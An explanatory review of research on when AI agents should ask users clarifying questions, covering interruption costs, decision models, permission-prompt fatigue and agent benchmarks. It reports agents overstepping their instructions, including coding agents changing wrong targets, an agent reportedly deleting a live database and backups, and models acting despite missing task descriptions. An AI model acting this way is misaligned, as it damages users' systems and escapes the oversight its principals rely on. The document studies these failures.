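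The experiment shows that disagreement between networks can reveal an unfamiliar situation, at least for small image classifiers. A wrong label gave a reward of 0 and had no later consequences, so the agent could not fall into a trap. Asking for help gave a reward of 0.25, however often the agent asked.

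## What does a question cost a busy person?

With a real person, the price of a question depends on when it arrives and on what else she has to answer. The calendar model put the whole price into one number, c, but it has four parts:

- the notification, which draws her attention even if she never replies,
- the time she spends reading the question and answering it,
- her recovery, meaning the time and effort it takes to pick up what she was doing before, and
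- the wait, during which the task may stand still.

Suppose the assistant has five questions for a user who is writing a report. Each takes half a minute to read and answer, and she needs two minutes to get back into the report after each interruption. Asked separately, the questions take 12.5 minutes, or 2.5 each. Sent together, they take 4.5 minutes, or 0.9 each, because she recovers only once. In the calendar model, with five weeks of invitations and answers that are right nine times in ten, a question was worth asking if it took less than 1.9 minutes. So the assistant should ask about those invitations if it can add the question to a batch, and otherwise decline them and see what happens. Batching delays the first question until the last is ready, which matters if an organiser needs a reply by ten o'clock.

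### What studies of interruptions have measured

Switching to a notification takes very little time. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged 2,267 hours of computer activity by 27 Microsoft employees over two weeks. Email and instant-message alerts interrupted them 3.74 times an hour on average. When people responded within 15 seconds, they took about two seconds to switch to the program that had alerted them.

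Most of the time a question takes up comes before and after the reply. Iqbal and Horvitz divide an interruption into three phases. In the preparation phase, the person may save a file or finish a sentence. In the diversion phase, she deals with the alert and may open other programs. In the resumption phase, she returns to the task, which they counted as resumed only when she had spent more than 15 seconds back in it.

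In laboratory experiments, people resume their work faster if an interruption comes at the end of a subtask, and an interruption disrupts them less if it concerns their current work. Recovery is therefore partly predictable. According to the survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), Iqbal and Bailey built a statistical model that predicted recovery time from the structure of a task with 56 to 77 per cent accuracy. A calendar assistant could use much simpler evidence, for instance by holding a question about Thursday's meeting until the user opens Thursday's agenda.

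Researchers disagree about how much harm interruptions do overall. *Counting the Wait* (2026) summarises decades of work in which briefly suspending a task led to slower performance, more errors and a higher workload. But in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), people who were interrupted finished sooner than those who weren't, and did equally good work. They had worked faster to compensate, and they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. A working paper, *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), found that interruptions made tasks take longer but had no effect on stress, pressure or flow. In *The CESAW dataset* (2021), which uses time logs from industrial software projects, the impact of interruption time ranged from 3 to 20 per cent, depending on the project.

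These studies cover emails, messages and laboratory tasks, not questions from an AI agent, and they don't provide a standard number of minutes that a designer could use in a formula. They suggest that the same question can be much more or less disruptive an hour later. If Mark and colleagues are right, an assistant that measures only how long its user takes to finish her work will also miss part of how its questions affect her.

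### Searching before asking

Sometimes the agent can find the answer without asking her. Wang, Liu and Wang study this choice in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, using the example of an agent buying something for a manager who hasn't said how long she can wait for delivery. The limit may be in the records of earlier orders. In each period the agent can search those records or do *independent work*, which is any step that doesn't need the missing fact, such as extracting suppliers' prices. It can also send the manager a question and carry on while it waits for her answer. She is available in each period with probability a.

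The model deducts w for each period the task remains unfinished, c for each search, κ for each question sent, and η for each answer. If a search succeeds before the person replies, the agent withdraws the question, which spares her η but not κ.

Let p be the probability that the fact is in the records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

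q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ].

If the records contain the fact with probability p = 0.6, and a search finds a fact that is there with probability α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. It fails with probability 0.70, which includes a 0.30 probability that the fact was there and the agent missed it. After a failed search, the probability that the records contain the fact therefore falls to 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, and a second search has a 0.21 chance of success.

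| Failed searches | Chance that the fact is in the records | Chance that the next search succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

An agent with no independent work left needs only two thresholds, both on the number of failed searches. It sends the question when failures reach the first, and while the question is open, it stops searching when they reach the second. Suppose w and η are both 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. Once the question is open, a successful search saves the manager from having to answer, which is worth 1, and saves an expected two periods of waiting, which is worth 2. A search is then worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 0.1/3, or 3.3 per cent, so the agent stops after five failures.

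The larger κ is, the longer the agent should search before sending the question, because a search that succeeds before then also avoids κ. If κ is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and search while it waits. It should ask after one failed search if κ is 3, after three if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60, which is longer than it would search with a question already open.

The model has no separate term for recovery. If questions pop up on the manager's screen, her recovery time belongs in κ, because she loses it even if the agent withdraws the question a minute later. If she opens a list of questions between tasks, κ may be close to zero. So a designer who replaces pop-ups with a list should expect a well-designed agent to ask sooner.

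### Why an agent with other work may ask earlier

An agent that has plenty to do while it looks for the answer might seem to have less reason to bother anyone. The model can give the opposite result. Take w, κ and η as 1, c as 0.1, and a and p as 0.5, and let a single search settle whether the fact is in the records. These are the expected total costs of the two plans:

| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if she is away |
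|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent with nothing else to do should search first, because otherwise it would spend the time waiting. The agent with work left should ask at once, because it can do that work while the manager answers, whereas a search would delay the work by a period. However, asking at once raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 0.50 to 0.75.

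The option to withdraw a question has a similar effect. If the agent with work left had to stop searching once it asked, it should search first, for a total of 3.60. If it can withdraw the question, the total falls to 3.55 and she gives more answers. In wider tests with repeated searches, one more unit of independent work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88 per cent of the settings. Wang, Liu and Wang conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's attention.

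### Several agents, one person

People now run several agents at once. Wang, Liu and Wang show two coding agents in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, that stop at the same moment, each with a question for the user. One question is which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other is whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. While the person answers one question, the other agent waits.

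No score based on a question's urgency and the chance that the agent will find the answer itself always ranks the questions on her list in the best order. Suppose that she is always available and can answer one question per period, that one search settles whether the records hold the answer, and that searches and questions take almost no effort.

| Task | Loss per period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
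|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 |

With only A and B, she should answer A first while B's agent searches, for an expected total of 6.10, compared with 6.135 if she starts with B. When C is added, she should start with B, for an expected total of 7.36, compared with 7.65 if she starts with A. If she answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and B and C will both need her afterwards. If she answers B first, A's agent has a three-in-four chance of finding its own answer, which leaves her free for C. A and B are the same in both cases, so a score computed from each task alone can't give the right order both times.

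Finding the best order takes far too much computation for more than a few tasks, so the researchers approximate it from pairs. For each pair of tasks, they calculate the extra cost of sharing one person instead of having one each. If neither agent can search or do other work, this extra cost is the smaller of the two delay losses multiplied by the expected wait for an answer. For example, if the losses are 4 and 1 and the person is available half the time, the expected wait is 2 and the extra cost is 1 × 2 = 2. Their Pairwise Coordination Policy adds these extra costs to the costs of the separate tasks and picks the plan with the lowest estimated total. The policy is optimal when at most two tasks still lack an answer. When only the person can supply the answers, its cost is at most twice the optimum.

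On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, the method's cost was on average 0.07 per cent above the optimum, and 1.87 per cent above it in the worst case. Its average cost was also lower than that of three common rules: 18 per cent lower than always asking about the most urgent task, 31 per cent lower than asking in random order, and 29 per cent lower than having each agent search once and then ask. Most of that gain comes from weighing searches against questions. A version that did so for each task separately, ignoring that the tasks share one person's attention, was only 1.24 per cent above the optimum on average, though its worst case was 21 per cent above. The advantage of accounting for her shared attention grew with the number of tasks, reaching 12 per cent with 48.

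In a case study, GPT-6.1 Sol agents each had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that met an unstated delivery limit. They made no errors in 640 choices, so any difference in cost came from how each policy scheduled searches and questions. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two others when the person was always available and searches had a high cost. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches had a high cost, it saved 11 per cent over the version that treated tasks separately. This average is rough because savings varied widely between the ten sets of tasks in each setting, but it is close to the 9 per cent the model had predicted.

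A script played the person in these tests. It answered one question per period and never made a mistake or tired. In the synthetic cases, sending a question cost 0.1 and answering it cost 0.5, so the results are weak evidence about questions that interrupt concentrated work. The agents also couldn't act on a guess and fix the result later, though that is often the main alternative to asking.

### How long a question can wait

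In the model, every period of delay carries the same penalty. In practice, delay does little harm while the agent is doing work that doesn't depend on the answer, but a lot of harm once the agent builds on a wrong assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this by supplying answers at fixed points in a task.

They took 84 task variants with some necessary information missing and ran them with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on one set, DeepSeek V3.2, more than 6,000 runs in all. For each model and task, they first measured how many actions the model took with full instructions. Then they ran the incomplete version and inserted the missing fact after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of that number, as a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask anything themselves. The missing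 information was of four kinds:

- the goal, such as the format of the result,
- the input, such as where to find the data,
- a constraint, such as which dates to include, and
- the context, meaning background knowledge.

The table gives the scores for the two task sets with the clearest results. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains repairs to real code. Each score is the percentage chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

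| Missing information | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% of the task | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

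On MCP-Atlas, timing mattered most for answers about the user's goal. An answer raised the score by 38 points when it came after 10 per cent of the task, but by only 4 at the halfway mark. In one task the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, and without further instructions every model produced JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. Models told early that she wanted CSV wrote it from the start. When told at the halfway mark, two models in three had to throw away three to five actions, and by 90 per cent all of them had finished in the wrong format.

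Information about inputs kept some of its value for longer, partly because agents could find it themselves. Agents that weren't told which table held the customer records listed the tables and looked. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers of all three kinds in the table still helped, which contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no clarification. The clearest support for that claim is the input row for MCP-Atlas, where agents scored 25 with an answer 90 per cent of the way through the task and 33 with no answer.

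Some of these differences are probably noise, since most rows are based on only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model. The other results are even weaker. The results for constraints on MCP-Atlas are uninformative because the agents scored 12 even with full instructions. On the third set, a simulated office called TheAgentCompany, they scored at most 29 with full instructions, and timing made little difference. There were too few context tasks to draw a conclusion. Gulati and colleagues found a statistically significant benefit only when the missing goal or constraint was critical to success, and only up to 30 per cent of the way through the task.

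Late answers also wasted more work. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0 to 22 per cent as the answer came later. Gulati and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on wasted work, since some of those actions taught the agent something useful.

This experiment supplied answers without anyone asking for them or spending time on them, so the scores measure only how much a question could help. Still, there are two reasons to ask about goals early. The answer is most useful at the start, and a person who has just handed over a task is probably still thinking about it, so a question would interrupt her little.

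### Approving without reading

So far we have assumed that the person reads every question before answering it. But many questions from today's agents are requests for permission to do things like run a command or delete a file, and people often approve them without much thought.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said reviewing requests defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People probably overstate their care in a survey, and in a smaller sample in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 read the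 prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that an automatic check will replace most permission prompts in the company's coding agent, and reports that users approve 97 per cent of prompts. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual, but habit is a plausible reason for the decline.

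These rates can determine whether a question is worth asking. Suppose that one command in 200 would lose the user five hours, and that each prompt takes her ten seconds. If she refuses 17 per cent of bad commands, a prompt saves her about 15 seconds on average. If she refuses 5 per cent, it saves her 4.5 seconds, less than the prompt takes, and the agent should stop asking or find another safeguard. Each prompt may also make her less attentive to the next, an effect that the four-part estimate of a question's burden leaves out.

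A user may therefore stop more dangerous actions if the agent asks less often. Suppose a session has 100 actions, one of them dangerous, and the user refuses a dangerous command 17 per cent of the time during the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent afterwards. If the agent asks about every action, she stops the dangerous one about 11 per cent of the time. If it asks only about the ten that look riskiest, and the dangerous one is among them nine times in ten, she stops it about 15 per cent of the time. Both rates are too low to rely on for a command that deletes a company's database.

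Better prompts should help too. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its permission prompts. Plans may contain more to object to, but the gap shows that the same people don't approve everything by reflex. A request to run a script, by contrast, gives the user almost no information about what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to decide.

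Writing rules in advance does not easily remove the need for questions. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The rules people wrote themselves blocked fewer of the agent's unauthorised actions than approving each action did, and people had explicitly approved most of the unauthorised actions that went through. Many of the rules told the agent to ask. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that commercial agents often offer only one other choice, letting a language model review the actions, which gives the user little control.

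The results on deference assumed that a person's permission carries information about what is good for her. Suppose one command in a hundred is dangerous, and a user approves 97 per cent of the safe ones and, like Anthropic's testers, 86.4 per cent of the dangerous ones. Her approval lowers the probability of danger only from 1 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. An agent that assumed she caught 95 per cent of dangerous commands would estimate that probability at 0.05 per cent and go ahead overconfidently.

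The same mistake can distort what an agent learns about a user's wishes. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. If the calendar user would approve 95 per cent of proposals to decline a meeting whether or not she wanted her hours back, thirty approvals in a row should not move the assistant's belief from 0.7.

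## Do language-model agents ask when they should?

Most of the agents discussed so far follow a written rule for choosing between asking and acting. An agent built on a language model usually has no such rule. Whether it asks depends on what its training rewarded, its instructions, and its *harness*, the software that feeds it information, runs the commands it proposes, and may give it a tool for asking questions.

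### What training rewards

Developers first train a model to predict text. They then tune it on examples of good replies and on ratings, in which a person or another model picks the better of two replies to the same message. A rater who judges only one turn of a conversation will often prefer a reply that answers over one that asks a question, because the question has not yet given the user anything.

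Suppose the calendar user writes "Move my call with Sam to Thursday", but she has calls with two people called Sam, and the assistant is 60 per cent sure which one she means. If it moves that call, raters give it 1 point when the guess is right and 0 when it is wrong, so guessing earns 0.6 on average. If it asks "Which Sam?", they give it 0.3, because it hasn't moved the call yet. Training on these ratings teaches the model to guess. If the raters instead scored the conversation after her next message, asking would let the assistant move the right call every time and earn 1 point, minus perhaps 0.05 for the trouble of answering.

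Zhang, Knox and Choi made this argument in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024). Their method simulates the user's reply to a question and rates the question by the answer that follows. *CollabLLM* (2025) also uses a simulated user, and rewards a reply for its estimated effect on the rest of the conversation. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, training methods for clarification typically assume that questions carry a fixed burden. Some also ignore that the user could often correct a wrong guess just by replying "No, the other Sam", and this omission favours asking.

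A model can also learn to ask too much. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to ask according to the value of the answer. On a mix of vague and complete instructions, its agent asked for clarification on 86 per cent of the vague ones and judged correctly whether to ask on 84 per cent of all of them. Other methods that asked about as often differed a lot in how well they judged, so a high rate of asking is weak evidence that a model knows when to ask.

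Developers also train agents on recordings of completed tasks. This may teach agents to pay less attention to the task, because a model can predict a recorded action by continuing a familiar sequence of steps, without checking what the user wanted. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) followed seven models through this kind of training and found that their internal attention to the task description fell overall, while their attention to the current situation rose.

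Attention is an indirect measure, so the researchers also replaced the task with one for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models repeated the recorded action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. A modified training method that penalised models for depending less on the task description raised one model's success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent.

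### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish guidance on when models should ask. In its Model Spec, a public document on model behavior, OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the trouble of asking a question, and often to go ahead while stating the assumption. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to avoid long waits during independent work, for example by asking a question and continuing to work until it gets an answer, and to be most willing to pause before a destructive step. This guidance is close to what follows from the models discussed earlier, though neither company quantifies the trouble of a question or the harm of a mistake.

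Instead of asking or silently guessing, an agent can go ahead and state its assumption. *AgentHabit* (2026) therefore separates agents that flag their assumptions from agents that treat a guess as fact. The difference matters when the agent relies on the user to correct it, because the user is more likely to notice that an agenda is for the wrong meeting if the draft begins "I assumed you meant the budget meeting".

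### Calculating whether to ask

A designer can also add a rule for choosing between asking and acting, without training the model further. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built such a rule in *Value of Information*. As in REVOIR, the language model estimates at each turn what the user might want, writes a few questions and simulates the answers. The program then asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds the penalty for asking it, and otherwise acts. Unlike REVOIR, the rule uses only questions with a fixed set of possible answers and leaves out corrections after the assistant has acted.

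In the main test, the agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or to diagnose a patient with one of 15 conditions, for 10 points. The alternatives were never asking, letting the model decide when to stop, asking a fixed number of questions, and stopping once the model reported a certain level of confidence. The table gives the combined score for ten animal games and one diagnosis, after deducting points for every question. For each of the last two methods, it shows the score with the best setting the researchers tried.

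| Method | GPT-4.1, price 0.01 | GPT-4.1, price 0.05 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, price 0.01 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, price 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model decides when to stop | 10.26 | 2.89 | 5.96 | 3.79 |
| Best fixed number of questions | 14.40 | 8.30 | 5.40 | 1.75 |
| Best confidence level | 11.49 | 7.84 | 5.38 | 2.21 |
| Value of information | 14.14 | 9.07 | 7.38 | 4.05 |

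The new rule did best in three of the four columns. With GPT-4.1 and a very small penalty per question, asking a fixed 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis did slightly better. But a designer has to find the right number by trial for every task and penalty, while the new rule needs only the penalty.

Two games show why the stakes matter. In a diagnosis game, the model was 90 per cent confident after nine questions, but its answer was wrong. An agent that stops at 90 per cent confidence would have stopped there. Under the new rule, the estimated value of the ninth question was still 0.70, far above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, so the agent continued and had the right diagnosis after the thirteenth. In an animal game, the agent using the new rule stopped after eight questions with the right answer, though it was only 55 per cent confident. The agent using the confidence threshold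 asked seventeen questions and gave the same answer.

The gains were smaller on other tasks. When GPT-4.1 had to predict which of three flights a user would choose, the rule scored 0.25 at the higher penalty per question, and asking the best fixed number of questions scored 0.22. When it had to buy a product from a vague request, the rule scored 0.52 at the same penalty, while never asking would have scored 0.54.

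In a separate test with Gemini, Dong and colleagues tried a wider range of penalties for asking. The rule beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05, but scored 0.90 points below it at 0.10. At 0.20 the rule scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates that asks only when it expects a net gain should not do worse on average than one that never asks, so Gemini must have overestimated the value of the answers. One possible reason is that it re-estimates its beliefs from scratch after each imagined answer instead of updating them by Bayes' rule, so just imagining an answer can make those beliefs look more certain than they should be. The researchers also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diagnoses than for animals.

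### When asking competes with shooting

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of questions instead of putting a price on them. It adapts the game of Battleship for two cooperating players. The Captain tries to sink ships hidden on an 8 × 8 board, and on each turn can either fire at a square or ask the Spotter a question. The Spotter sees the whole board but can only answer yes or no. Each game allows 40 shots and 15 questions.

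Their program for the Captain samples many boards that fit what she knows so far. It looks for the question that would tell her most about the board, assuming that one answer in ten is wrong, and estimates her best shot's chance of hitting now and after the answer. It asks the question when 0.95 times the chance after the answer is higher than the chance now, and otherwise it shoots. If her best shot has a 50 per cent chance now and would have a 60 per cent chance after the answer, she should ask, because 0.95 × 60 = 57. If the answer would raise the chance only to 52 per cent, she should shoot, because 0.95 × 52 = 49.4.

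Forty-two people played 126 games in pairs, and pairs that asked more questions tended to aim better. Language models then played the Captain on the same boards, with GPT-5 as the Spotter. The aim score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

- GPT-5 scored 0.72 without the program, GPT-4o scored 0.45, and the small model Llama-4-Scout scored 0.37.
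- People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions a game and saved some for later. The weaker models used 14 or 15, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them all at the start.
- When the program only picked better questions, the two weaker models gained no more than 0.03, because they did not turn the answers into better shots.
- When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout scored 0.76 and GPT-4o scored 0.78. Llama-4-Scout then beat people in about 82 per cent of matched games and GPT-5 in 67 per cent.

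The third result supports a condition of Good's theorem, that an agent must choose the best action given the answer it hears. GPT-5 gained little from better questions or shots, perhaps because it was already choosing both well, and the researchers could not afford to test the complete program on it. Battleship is also an easy case for asking, because the Captain wants a fact that the Spotter can see, nobody counts the Spotter's time, and a miss wastes only one shot.

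### Coding agents with vague instructions

A wrong guess by a coding agent can do much more harm. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 maintenance tasks for live software, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it named the action, how clearly it named the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or one many people share. The agents worked on isolated copies and simulated services, with permission prompts switched off.

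An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The last column gives the share of each agent's actions that overstepped, calculated from the rates Ji and colleagues report.

| Harness and model | Asked | Acted | Overstepped when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 83.0% | 56% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 57.5% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 48.1% | 68% |
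| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 47.7% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 48.4% | 56% |

Agents that asked more often overstepped less often overall, because they acted less. But when they acted, they were no more careful than the agent that almost never asked. An agent that identified the dangerous cases and asked about them should have a lower rate in the last column. This comparison is rough because the models differ in skill, but it suggests that the agents were poor at choosing when to ask.

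The agents asked more often when the target was unclear, but they still acted too often in those cases. When an instruction named its target exactly, 68 per cent of the actions were safe and correct, compared with 9 per cent when the target was vaguest. Agents acted about as often whatever the possible damage, in 65.5 per cent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 per cent on shared ones. Under Horvitz's rule, an agent should be more certain before acting when a wrong action would cause a larger loss.

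Ji and colleagues describe the test as a stress test of agents working without supervision, not a forecast of accidents. An agent might also reasonably take switched-off permission prompts as a sign that the user doesn't want interruptions. Some of the models are small, and developers have since released much stronger models.

Newer models show similar problems. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and created six incomplete versions of each, leaving the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in all. Unclear goals cut the task completion rate by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask and received no reply. Unclear constraints cut that rate by only 2 points, but the share of runs that respected the constraints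 fell by 73 points.

Huang and colleagues found that how often an agent asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Ji and colleagues concluded that a tendency to ask belongs mainly to the model and that the harness only modifies it. Huang and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because they tested every model in every harness. Even Ji and colleagues saw the same model ask three times as often in one harness as in another, a difference they suspect came from a built-in question tool.

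Even with such a tool, models differ widely in how often they ask. Gulati and colleagues gave three models a question tool and ran each through 100 sessions of simulated office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43 per cent of the way through the task and Claude halfway through, well after the point when learning the goal helped most in the researchers' other experiment.

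### How much asking recovers

An agent that asks still has to ask the right questions and use the answers. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 programming tasks built from real jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent began with an incomplete request and could ask a client, played by a language model, any number of questions. It then had to write the software without further contact, and succeeded only if the software passed every test.

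For two models, the researchers also measured what happened without any contact and with all the requirements supplied at the start.

| Tasks passed | No contact | Questions first | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking recovered 62 per cent of the possible gain for one model and 52 per cent for the other. Among the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67 per cent of tasks after asking. Depending on the model, agents misstated 3 to 6 per cent of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained to them. The instructions told every agent to clarify first, and questions carried no penalty, so the results show how well models ask when told to, not whether they would choose to ask.

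In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, 69 per cent of the requirements missing from the first request came up within the first quarter of the conversation. Li and colleagues take this as support for asking early, though they can't tell from the messages when the freelancers began work.

Asking helps only if the client knows the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which payments in an online shop keep timing out, and the owner asks an agent to add a feature that retries them. The shop's records show that a payment that times out has usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, and the agent can learn it only by reading the records, so the agent should search before asking.

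Liu, Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements. The first instruction covered at most two of them. Eight leading models succeeded 53 to 67 percentage points less often than when they had full instructions, although they could investigate, ask a simulated user questions and submit their work up to four times. After a failed submission, the user reported a resulting problem, such as a customer who had paid twice. Models scored 16 to 34 points higher when their prompt told them to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed rather than carry it out literally, but they still scored well below their results with full instructions.

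### What happens in use

Incomplete requests are common in real use. Liu, Liu and colleagues examined 100 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, and in 56 of them the first instruction left out something the task turned out to need. By studying the project, agents could have worked out 52 per cent of the useful requirements that people added later. For the rest, the agent would have had to ask or wait for a correction.

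Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that, on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as its users interrupted it. Experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often, so they seem to have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The figures come from the product's own developer, and they don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

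Some agents have gone well beyond their instructions. Ji and colleagues recount the PocketOS incident of 2026, in which an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

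### Missing the gap, or seeing it and going ahead

An agent may fail to ask when it should because it doesn't notice that something is missing, or because it notices and goes ahead anyway. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) treats noticing as the first step, since a model that can't tell what is missing won't ask for it. The experiments show both failures, and which one occurs seems to depend on how obvious it is that something is missing.

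Liu, Lin and colleagues tested whether five models would ask questions when the task description was missing. Partway through tasks in three simulated settings, the researchers replaced the description with "xxxx". The models could still see what they had done so far, and their instructions allowed them to ask a question instead of acting. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81 per cent of its responses in a household, 37 per cent in a set of science experiments and 95 per cent in an online shop. The three Qwen models acted in at least 88 per cent of responses in every setting.

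Many of these responses show that the model had noticed the task was missing. In the online shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted in 960 of 1,000 responses and acknowledged the missing task in 920 of those. A model that has already chosen a product's size and colour can guess that the next step is to buy it, but it can't tell whether the user wanted that product.

The models acted without asking most often when the situation suggested an obvious next step. In the simulated household, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7 per cent of responses when its earlier moves pointed to such a step, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf. When it still had to choose between objects or places, it acted in 28.9 per cent. The model is able to ask, but it can continue a familiar sequence of steps when it should ask instead. Continuing is sometimes reasonable because earlier steps are evidence of what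 the user wants, but they are weaker evidence than the task description, which the user could have supplied in one sentence.

When the gap is hidden, agents more often seem not to notice it, because an instruction that leaves out a rule looks complete. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that asked had received complete information, agents would have finished more tasks, but most of the constraint violations would have remained. This suggests that agents seldom asked about rules nobody had mentioned. Most of the failures that Liu, Liu and colleagues analysed were also failures to find or use evidence. Agents fixed the reported fault without looking for the rule behind it, never opened the record that mattered, or ignored evidence in their own test output.

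More reasoning doesn't reliably solve either problem, since models asked even less at higher reasoning settings in the tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. A built-in question tool may help an agent, but only once it has noticed a gap. An agent that sees nothing to ask about has to investigate first, by reading the shop's payment records before it writes the retry feature.
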